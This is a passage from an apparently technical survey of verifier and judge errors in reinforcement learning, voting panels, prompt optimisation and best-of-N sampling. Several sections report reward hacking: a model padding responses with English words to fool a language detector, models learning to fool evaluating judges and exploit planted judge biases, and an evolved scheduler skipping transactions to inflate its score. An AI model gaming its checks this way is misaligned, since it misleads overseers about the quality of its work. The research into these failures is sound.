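A verifier can also give wrong rewards because its answer key is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined an earlier claim that models learn well even when every answer in the key is wrong. The key consisted of answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of them were right. They had been marked wrong because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or because the checking software failed to recognise an equivalent form.

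Zhu and Kang trained the same model on only the 12,769 problems with wrong answers. It was 8.5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than when trained with correct answers, depending on the test, and did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

The model earned 149% more reward from the wrong answer key than from the correct one, because it already tended to make the mistakes in the wrong key. When the key's answer to a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so *r* is 1 and *J* equals −*f*. The more often the model makes the key's mistake, the further *J* falls below zero, and each time the mistake is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

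*J* doesn't explain everything in these experiments. When Zhu and Kang used random answers as the key, almost none of the model's answers could match it, so *J* should have been close to zero and the model should have drifted. Instead, its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level.

Errors in answer keys written by people cause similar losses. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a data set for translating questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 62% of them. Training on the corrected examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals, across five models.

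Gupta and Joshi point out that "an imperfect verifier is good enough" and "noisy data is destructive", which sound contradictory, are claims about different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so a question with reversed rewards in one round would usually have correct ones in the next. By contrast, a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same mistake every time.

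The measured losses are also closer than the titles suggest. At an error rate of 10%, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, and Plesner and colleagues found a loss of less than one. At 50%, randomly reversing rewards stops learning altogether, while some learning is still possible with an answer key that is half wrong. "50% noise" is a different amount of error in the two kinds of study, because a reversal rewards every wrong answer to a question, while a wrong entry in the key rewards only the answers that match it. More training can partly make up for random reversals at lower rates, but it only reinforces the mistakes in a key.

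### What harsh judges cost

False rejections leave some right answers unrewarded. The loss is greatest on hard questions, where right answers are already scarce and, as Zhou and colleagues found, judges reject a larger share of them. Suppose a model samples eight answers to such a question and only one is right. If the judge rejected every wrong answer, and rejected right ones at the 49% rate from the study's hardest problems, about half of such groups would get eight zeros and the model would learn nothing from them.

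A mild version of this happens with ordinary rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV* used a small model to recheck the answers that such a checker rejected. The trained model's final score rose from 51.82 to 54.46. If a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the model learns nothing in that subject, however long it trains.

Systematic false rejections can also teach a model to match the judge's biases. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues gave no reward to any response in English. Qwen learned to do the math in Chinese and still became accurate, though more slowly. OLMo instead got around the rule by inserting repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses.

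Both models kept improving because they could still give right answers in an acceptable style, but they also learned behaviour that nobody wanted. The same could happen with the code reviewers that invent requirements. If a reviewer rejects every circuit without a particular style of reset, a model trained on its verdicts would presumably learn to add that reset. This would do little harm where the reset is optional, but it would break circuits whose specification calls for something else.

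A verifier's preference for a particular format can also lower the trained model's accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected correct answers that lacked the typesetting code, OLMo reached 84.6%, almost nine points below its score with error-free rewards, while Qwen lost only half a point.

### Training against a rubric

A model trained against a rubric can learn the weaknesses of both the judge and the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with rubric judges of different strengths. Gupta and Joshi report that with a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. This share showed no such trend with a strong judge.

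Even with a strong judge, the responses seem to have become worse overall. Three leading models compared the trained medical model with its starting version. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting version on 78.4% when they judged the responses as a whole. On science questions, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

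The rubric rewarded responses for including listed points but not for other qualities, such as relevance and brevity. A response could therefore gain credit it deserved under the rubric while getting longer and less precise. A more accurate judge can't fix this, because the verdicts on the listed criteria may already be correct.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect exploitation during training. Every 20 steps, a second, stronger judge from another model family scores the same responses as the training judge. If the training judge is always too generous by the same small amount, the gap between the two judges' scores stays constant. Such an offset also has no effect on GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score. A widening gap means that the model is learning what raises the training judge's scores in particular.

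The judge used for evaluation can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge evaluating them. One model reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to see when a model finds them. Gupta and Joshi report that models began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to find biases that were less closely related to the task. A short training run can therefore make a judge look safe when a longer one would expose its weaknesses.

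### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and their rates are known, developers can correct the rewards. Subtracting the false-acceptance rate and dividing by *J* gives

corrected reward = (observed reward − *f*) / *J*

For the MATH-500 judge, an accepted answer would get a corrected reward of (1 − 0.336)/0.502 = 1.32 and a rejected one −0.336/0.502 = −0.67. Right answers would then average exactly 1 and wrong answers exactly 0, as with a perfect verifier. A smaller *J* makes the corrected rewards more extreme, so single updates are less reliable even though the average is still right.

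GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, because it removes any constant that is added to every reward or that multiplies every reward. Gupta and Joshi note that the published methods therefore apply their corrections after normalisation. Egashira and colleagues observe that one such correction amounts to a change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Changing the learning rate can make up for a weakened signal, but it does not show which verdicts were wrong.

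Correcting for wrong rewards brings mostly modest gains. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports improvements of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, with error rates estimated from labelled examples. Cai and colleagues' method needs only the false-rejection rate, which it estimates by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when a format error was deliberately planted in the checker, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

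Zhu and Kang tried Cai and colleagues' correction on answer keys that repeated the model's mistakes. It did not consistently improve results, even with the true error rates supplied. Models trained with it on the uncorrected database examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected examples. An average error rate doesn't identify which entries in the key are wrong. Four other modified versions of GRPO did not solve the problem either. Researchers have not yet tested such corrections on false acceptances that a model can exploit, where the error rates change as the model learns.

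Occasional correct verdicts can help in those cases. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a perfect one. When they used the perfect one at every tenth step, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers.

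## Asking again and polling several judges

Developers rarely have a perfect verifier to alternate with a faulty one, but they can ask one judge the same question several times, or ask several judges, and then average the scores or take a majority vote. Either method reduces random errors, but with current models the extra votes improve accuracy far less than their number suggests.

### What averaging can do

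Suppose *n* judges score one answer. Each score is the answer's true quality, plus a bias *b* that all the judges share, plus an individual error. The individual errors average zero and have variance *σ*², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum consists of *n* variances of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the mean score = *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n* = *rσ*² + (1 − *r*)*σ*² / *n*

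The mean of independent scores would have variance *σ*² divided by their number. The correlated judges are therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Nine judges with an *r* of 0.44 provide about as much information as two independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99).

| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
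| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.3 |

However many judges vote, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*.

The shared bias *b* doesn't appear in these formulas because averaging doesn't change it. The mean squared error of the average score is *b*² plus the variance above. If every judge scores long answers one point too high, the average of a thousand judges' scores will also be one point too high.

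A bias that judges share usually affects only some of the work they assess. They all go wrong on the same pieces, so their errors are correlated when measured across many pieces of work. A high measured *r* is therefore often a sign of shared bias.

### Asking one judge again

Mahmud tried repeated sampling on the hardware modules, drawing five verdicts on each from three models and taking the majority. Compared with a single verdict given without sampling randomness, accuracy changed by between −1.3 and 0 percentage points. The counts show why:

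| Model | Five right | Five wrong | Split | Single verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 213 | 2 | 13 | 97.4% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 205 | 9 | 14 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 184 | 28 | 16 | 83.8% | 83.3% |

Voting could make a difference only on modules where the verdicts were split, and the majority was right on 20 of those 43. GPT-5.4's majority was wrong on 38 modules, and on 28 of those all five verdicts were wrong. These counts imply a correlation of 0.84 to 0.90 among its repeated errors, which makes its five votes worth about 1.1 independent votes. Claude Haiku 5.5's errors were less uniform, and seven of its nine wrong majorities came from split votes.

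Other judges are much less consistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict. It took three verdicts to match that majority 90% of the time and 11 to match it 95% of the time. The judges were almost fully consistent on about half of the questions. On the other half, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

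The task probably explains much of the contrast with the hardware reviews. Yagubyan deliberately paired responses of similar quality, which the judges scored above 9 out of 10 on average, so there was often little reason to prefer either. Sampling randomness also contributed. When it was turned down to zero, the share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

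Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two responses between trials. If a judge tends to favour whichever response comes first, repeating the question in the same order would preserve that preference. Shuffling makes the preference help each response about equally often, so a majority vote can cancel it. A systematic error can therefore become a random one if the property that triggers it varies between votes.

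### A stable verdict can be wrong

Yagubyan's figures measure consistency, because they compare each verdict with the judge's own majority verdict and not with a correct answer. A judge that always preferred the longer response would make no errors by this standard, even when the shorter response was better. The paper nevertheless counts minority verdicts as "incorrect outcomes" and estimates that with 11 trials about 5% of outcomes would be incorrect.

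The results show that a stable verdict need not be correct. The two judges' majority verdicts differed on seven of the 29 questions, so if those questions had right answers, at least one judge was wrong on each. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases.

An invented example shows how far consistency and accuracy can diverge. A judge evaluates 100 answers. On 80 of them, each verdict has a 90% chance of being right. On the other 20, something misleads the judge and the chance is 30%. Verdicts on the same answer are independent of each other.

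| Verdicts per answer | Matches the judge's long-run majority | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 78% |
| 5 | 96% | 83% |
| 11 | 98% | 82% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

A single verdict matches the long-run majority about as often as it did for Yagubyan's judges. As votes are added, consistency rises to 100%, while accuracy rises by a few points and then falls again. Voting corrects the occasional errors on the 80 easier answers. It also removes the verdicts that were correct by chance on the 20 misleading ones, so a judge that was wrong about an answer only some of the time can become wrong about it every time.

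### Polling different models

Different models might make different mistakes, which would lower *r*. Mahmud used some of the modules to choose three reviewers, then tested their majority vote on the rest. The vote was right on 97.4% of modules, the same as the best single reviewer, Claude Haiku 5.5, so it came no closer to the accuracy that independent votes would give.

The best three in hindsight were Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Their vote reached 98.2%, with four errors instead of Claude Haiku 5.5's six. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have made about one error, so it achieved roughly 40% of the possible reduction. That estimate depends on a difference of two modules and on choosing the three models after seeing the results. One of the four errors was on the module that all twelve models rejected, where the label was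 probably wrong.

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules and were right on 217 of those. An engineer could accept the reviewers' shared verdicts and simulate only the nine modules they disagreed on.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items sampled from each of four tests. Three of the tests, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, concern how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. Each item in these three had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the model picks the better of two responses, and the correct answers are fixed.

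Kohli estimated how nine independent judges would have performed by measuring how often each real judge made each kind of mistake and simulating judges whose mistakes were unrelated. For the sentence tests, the simulation used separate error rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot.

| Test | *r* | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Simulated independent votes |
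|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel closed about 1% of the gap between the best judge and independent votes. On the other three tests, it did worse than the best judge. The formula for effective votes can't explain that by itself, since it treats all judges as equally good. Weaker judges that share mistakes can outvote the best one.

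Panels still have some use, because finding the best judge requires knowing the correct answers. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points. A small panel provides most of that benefit. Five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22.

Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never have all agreed on a wrong label.

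### Why different models make the same mistakes

The correlation may arise partly because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli's simulation allowed for this by using disagreement among people to measure difficulty. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% when it was divided more finely into ten levels. This measure may miss some of the difficulty that models share, because an item can be hard for models and easy for people.

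Sharing a developer made little difference. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93. Lu and colleagues found that models judge other families' answers better than their own, but that doesn't mean two judges from different families will make different mistakes about a third model's answer.

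Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding sampling randomness barely changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Such reasoning doesn't help a panel if all its members follow the same wrong line of reasoning. Reasoning before the verdict did help several of Mahmud's hardware reviewers, so its effect depends on the task.

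Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sentence tests, about twice as many as the models. The comparison favours people, because a label counts as correct if more people chose it than any other. When there are only two labels, a majority of people can therefore never be counted as wrong, though a majority of models can. Some defensible verdicts may also have been counted as errors. In 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. However, *r* was highest on RewardBench, whose answers don't depend on a human vote, so disputed labels can't be the whole explanation.

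### Weighting the votes

A majority vote counts every judge equally, but giving more weight to reliable or unusual judges might work better. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy, which requires some questions with known answers. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates only from how the judges agree with one another. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between a majority vote and what independent votes would achieve.

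A third method gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

On MNLI, the majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items. On 51 of these, no judge gave the correct label, so no weighting of the votes could have recovered it. Weighting could have helped on the other 229, where at least one judge was right, but it was too hard to tell from the votes which one to trust.

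In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and hidden confounders, such as length or style, that influence several judges at once. Their method first separates direct links between particular judges from the influence of hidden factors on the whole panel. It then selects the hidden factor to treat as quality and combines the scores to estimate it, without using correct answers.

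The tests used 11 to 20 small models as judges. On six sets of answers with numerical ratings, the average error was 12.75% lower than with a majority vote and 17.37% lower than with a simple average. The largest reduction, 26.8%, was relative to a majority vote, on a set where a simple average already did much better than the vote. On that set, the error was about 9% lower than with the simple average.

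One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of six sets of yes-or-no and preference questions. But on preferences between Reddit replies, one version reached 69.5% and the other 54.3%, while a majority vote reached 62.6%. Someone without the correct answers would have needed another way to choose between the versions.

CARE also reduced false acceptances of responses without content. A majority vote accepted the bare phrase "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67.4% of the time, and CARE never did. But CARE eliminated false acceptances for only two of the six phrases and symbols tested, and it still accepted the other four between 37% and 50% of the time.

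Zhao and colleagues compare CARE with other ways of combining scores but don't estimate what independent judges would have achieved, so their gains can't be expressed as a share of the gap Kohli measured. Kohli argues that such methods face the same limit, partly because models from different developers share errors almost as much as models from the same developer do. I don't find this argument decisive, because CARE is meant to handle factors the whole panel shares.

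A more basic difficulty is telling quality from bias. CARE normally assumes that the strongest factor the judges share is quality. If length influenced all their scores more than quality did, CARE could mistake length for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption may fail. Agreement among the judges can reveal that they share several influences, but identifying which one is quality requires outside information or an assumption.

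### One checker and eight answers

A checker's errors can also be correlated across the answers it grades. In GRPO, this correlation limits how well a larger group of answers can average out the checker's mistakes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight math answers from a small Qwen model. The estimated correlation between checker errors within a group was 0.53, so eight answers average out errors only as well as 1.7 independent ones would.

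The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. If a checker can't read a certain kind of expression, it will probably fail on all eight answers that use it.

Part of the 0.53 correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others, as Xin acknowledges. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a checker errs on 10% of the answers to easy questions and 50% of the answers to hard ones. Even if its errors on any one question are independent, the correlation between errors on answers to the same question is 0.19 when all the questions are pooled. Xin calculated the 0.53 from the checker's verdicts without human labels, which makes it harder to separate the checker's mistakes from the model's repeated failures on hard questions.

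Xin's conclusion that adding more checkers would not solve the problem, because the correlation lies in the group of answers, seems too strong. A second checker that can read square roots could correct all eight verdicts at once, whereas eight more answers from the same model would probably be misjudged for the same reason. In Xin's comparison with human labels, a strict text match was right on 75.9% of answers, and a version that ignored spacing and some typesetting differences was right on 89.5%.

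Plesner and colleagues found that, in training, errors shared by a whole group of answers did less damage than the same proportion of errors scattered over single answers.

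## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate relies on a single score, which is usually the highest partly because of a chance error in the candidate's favor. Averaging uses every score, so scores that are too high and scores that are too low offset each other.

Suppose ten prompts each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and a search tests each one on 16 questions. If the results are independent, each prompt scores 70% on average, but the highest of the ten scores averages about 87%. Picking the highest score introduces the bias, since each prompt's score is unbiased on its own. This overestimate is called the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates, whereas an average becomes more accurate as more scores are included.

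### The size of the overstatement

Hu and Tang give a formula for candidates that differ in quality. A search writes *K* new versions of its incumbent and measures each one's gain on the same *n* examples. The true gains differ between versions, with a standard deviation of *s*. The measured gains also contain random errors, with a standard deviation of *e*. If both are normally distributed and independent, the measured gains have a standard deviation of

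*σ* = √(*s*² + *e*²)

The highest of *K* draws from a normal distribution is on average *κ* standard deviations above the mean, where *κ* is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. The winner therefore appears to lead the average of its generation (the versions written together) by *σκ*. The real share of that lead is the share of the variance that comes from true differences:

*h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

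true lead = *h*²*σκ*

overstatement = (1 − *h*²)*σκ*

An error in the incumbent's own score shifts every measured gain by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which version has the largest gain. On newly drawn examples, that error is zero on average.

Suppose four versions have true gains with a spread of 2 percentage points, and the noise variance is 0.05 per example. With 16 examples, *e* is √(0.05/16) = 0.056, or 5.6 points, so *σ* is 5.9 points and *h*² is 0.11. The winner appears to lead its generation's average by 6.1 points, of which 0.7 are real and 5.4 are luck.

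| Versions | Examples | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 256 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 16 | 16 | 1.2 points | 9.3 points |
| 16 | 256 | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |

Choosing from more versions gives a better one on average. But when the versions are scored on only 16 examples, going from four versions to 16 adds 0.5 points to the best scorer's true lead and 3.9 points to the amount by which its score overstates that lead.

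The best-scoring version in a generation can still be worse than the incumbent. If the four versions are on average 5 points worse than the incumbent, the one that scores best on 16 examples appears 1.1 points better but is really 4.3 points worse.

Testing one version at a time has the same problem, because requiring a version to beat the incumbent also favours lucky scores. Suppose a version is truly worse than the incumbent by *e*, the standard deviation of the error. It passes the test 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.53*e* on average. With 16 examples, that overestimate is about 8.5 points.

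### Models rewriting their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the formula on loops in which small Qwen models improved their own instructions. In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school-level word problems (GSM8K).

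Some runs also scored every version on 600 held-out examples. After the first generation, 4% to 39% of versions improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average change was a loss of 0.2 to 13.5 points. When the winner was picked using 16 examples, between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead over its generation was real.

The model's predictions were close on average for changes that loops adopted in the first generation. With 16 selection examples, those changes were overstated by 9.1 points, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 examples, they were overstated by 3.2 points, against a predicted 3.8. Predictions for single settings could be well off. On Banking77, for example, the overstatement was 12.9 points, against a predicted 7.0.

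Hu and Tang pre-registered the main study, fixing its hypotheses and design before the first run. They did eight runs for each setting and selection-set size. The gap in the table is the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Gap, 16 examples | Gap, 256 examples | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | +13.7 | +24.2 |
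| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | +14.0 | +20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | +1.5 | +3.1 |

Larger selection sets brought selection scores much closer to held-out performance on every dataset, but they clearly improved the instructions only on TREC. On GSM8K, the difference in held-out gain was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2. The average gain on GSM8K was about 3 points or less under every rule, so there may have been few good rewrites to find. On Banking77, loops with 16 examples increased selection scores by 12.5 points, but held-out performance ended slightly below where it started.

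The formula applies to one choice made on new examples, but these loops reused the same examples for 20 generations. With 16 examples, the incumbent's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points in the last ten.

The effect persisted when Hu and Tang used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and started from an already competent instruction. With 16 examples, scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 examples, scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0.

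### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

An obvious remedy is to adopt a new version only if its measured gain is large. If the average version changes accuracy by *μ*, and the errors are independent, the best rule for a single decision is to adopt the winner only when

measured gain > −*μe*² / *s*²

In the example with *μ* = −5 points, the threshold is 2.4 points with 256 examples. With 16 examples it is 39 points, so the best rule is to reject almost every candidate.

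Hu and Tang compared greedy selection, which adopts any winner with a positive measured gain, with three stricter rules. The first used a threshold calibrated on a pilot run. The second chose the winner on half of the examples and required it to beat the incumbent on the other half. The third required a statistically significant gain. With 16 examples, the calibrated rule ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy selection and the split-half rule 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on the two TREC settings because it also rejected most of the real improvements.

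When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on newly drawn examples, the calibrated rule beat greedy selection by 0.77 points per decision. This was mostly because it adopted changes less often, 8% of the time instead of 44%. Of the changes it adopted, 59% were harmful, compared with 58% under greedy selection. A stricter rule prevents some bad changes, but it doesn't help identify which high-scoring candidates are really good and which were lucky.

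Over a whole run, greedy selection may also be stricter than it looks, because an incumbent with an inflated score is hard to beat on reused examples. In one small trial, loops that drew new examples every generation adopted twice as many changes as loops that reused them, but gained 14.4 points rather than 21.3.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

The same overstatement appears in prompt optimisers that developers use. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts, has a model review failures and write new prompts, and returns the candidate that scores best on a validation set. Hu and Tang limited each run to 1,000 scored answers.

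| Task | Validation examples | Gain on the validation set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

On TREC with 16 examples, GEPA's validation score rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. Most of the difference comes from the winner's curse, which made the returned prompt score 14.1 points too high. The rest arose because the starting prompt happened to score about 5.5 points too low on the same small sets. GEPA uses these scores internally, and its developers reported their published results on separate test sets.

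A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but didn't improve the prompts it returned. Scoring a candidate on 256 examples takes 16 times as many scored answers as scoring it on 16, so the same budget allows far less search. In longer runs of 2,250 scored answers, GEPA's pool held 91 prompts when it used 16 validation examples and nine when it used 256, and the real gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points, respectively. With 16 examples, the extra search apparently made up for worse choices among the prompts.

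The two effects are easier to separate with MIPROv2, which writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and then searches among them. The candidates were therefore almost the same for both validation sizes. On TREC, the real gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation examples and 5.8 points with 16. On Banking77, the prompts chosen with 16 examples were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, although their validation scores showed a gain of 5 points.

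### When the error comes from a judge

In all of these experiments, the error came from small samples. Fixed rules, rather than a model, compared each answer with an answer key. The arithmetic still applies to model judges, because the formula depends only on how large the errors are and whether they differ between candidates.

Random mistakes by a judge add to *e* and so increase the overstatement, but using more examples or repeated verdicts reduces their effect. A judge that is equally generous to every candidate doesn't change which one wins. A judge that favours long answers gives an advantage to candidates that produce them. That error also adds to *e*, and scoring more examples doesn't reduce it.

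In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) derives an equivalent formula for panels of judges and simulates a leaderboard of 20 models. Adding judges reduces how much the winner's score is overstated, but only down to a floor set by the preferences the judges share.

Suppose four candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 4. With one judge, the winner's score is on average 3.7 points too high. Averaging nine judges with independent errors would reduce this excess to 0.8. If their errors correlate at 0.44, as those of Kohli's nine judges did on RewardBench, it falls only to 2.4, and adding more such judges can't bring it below 2.2.

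### Best-of-N sampling and the ceiling on accuracy

Best-of-N sampling makes a similar selection among answers to one question. In the simplest version, a judge accepts or rejects each of *N* answers, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *r* the false-rejection rate and *f* the false-acceptance rate. The judge accepts a share

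*A* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

of all answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the chance of submitting a right answer is

[*p*(1 − *r*) / *A*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*]

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on *N*. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. More sampling therefore brings their product closer to the first factor but cannot raise it any higher.

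The next table compares two judges on a question that a model gets right 20% of the time. The MATH-500 model judge rejects 16.2% of right answers and accepts 33.6% of wrong ones. The second judge is hypothetical, and it rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one.

| Answers sampled | At least one is right | Right answer submitted, MATH-500 judge | Right answer submitted, judge with no false acceptances |
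|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 4 | 59% | 35% | 34% |
| 16 | 97% | 38% | 81% |
| 64 | over 99% | 38% | over 99% |

Both judges have a *J* of about 0.5, and with four samples they do equally well. With 64 samples, the system using one judge is almost always right, and the system using the other is usually wrong. More sampling can make up for false rejections, because another right answer will eventually get through, but not for false acceptances, because it also produces more wrong answers for the judge to accept.

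False rejections matter most when there are few samples. Iyengar examined a model that judged AI agents' repairs to real software. With one attempt per problem, filtering the repairs with the judge lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt when the judge rejected a correct repair.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the ceiling well known in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short programs until one passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked it with much more thorough tests. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong.

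They also found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing power is free. The models solved the easy problems in the first few attempts, which left the hard ones, where a program that finally passed was more likely to be wrong.

This can be true even though stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, because stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the same kind of tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. At those rates, if the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every right program passes, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

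### The top of the scoring scale

Many systems submit the answer with the highest score instead of picking among accepted answers. The ceiling then depends on the very top of the judge's scale. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as *N* grows, accuracy approaches

*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*)

where *m* is how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get the judge's very highest scores. If a model is right 20% of the time and 40% of right answers but 8% of wrong ones get ten out of ten, *m* is 5 and accuracy approaches 56%. How well the judge separates answers that score four from answers that score six makes no difference to this limit.

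Tests with only a few samples can mislead. Dorner and colleagues found that, on one GSM8K question, several judges performed almost identically up to three samples and then diverged.

Accuracy can even fall as *N* grows, but only if some of the highest scores are less reliable than lower ones. An exploitable error has this effect. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the judge is perfect except that it gives the highest possible score to any answer containing a certain trick. The trick appears in 1% of answers, all of them wrong. With four samples, the submitted answer is right 96% of the time. With 100 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and accuracy falls to 37%.

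In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran evolutionary searches for programs that schedule database transactions and kept the best program from up to 40 runs. One program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. The scoring program didn't check for skipped transactions. Only two of the 40 runs with that search method found the trick, so a single run would probably have missed it, but taking the best of 40 was certain to pick it.

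### Best-of-N with real judges

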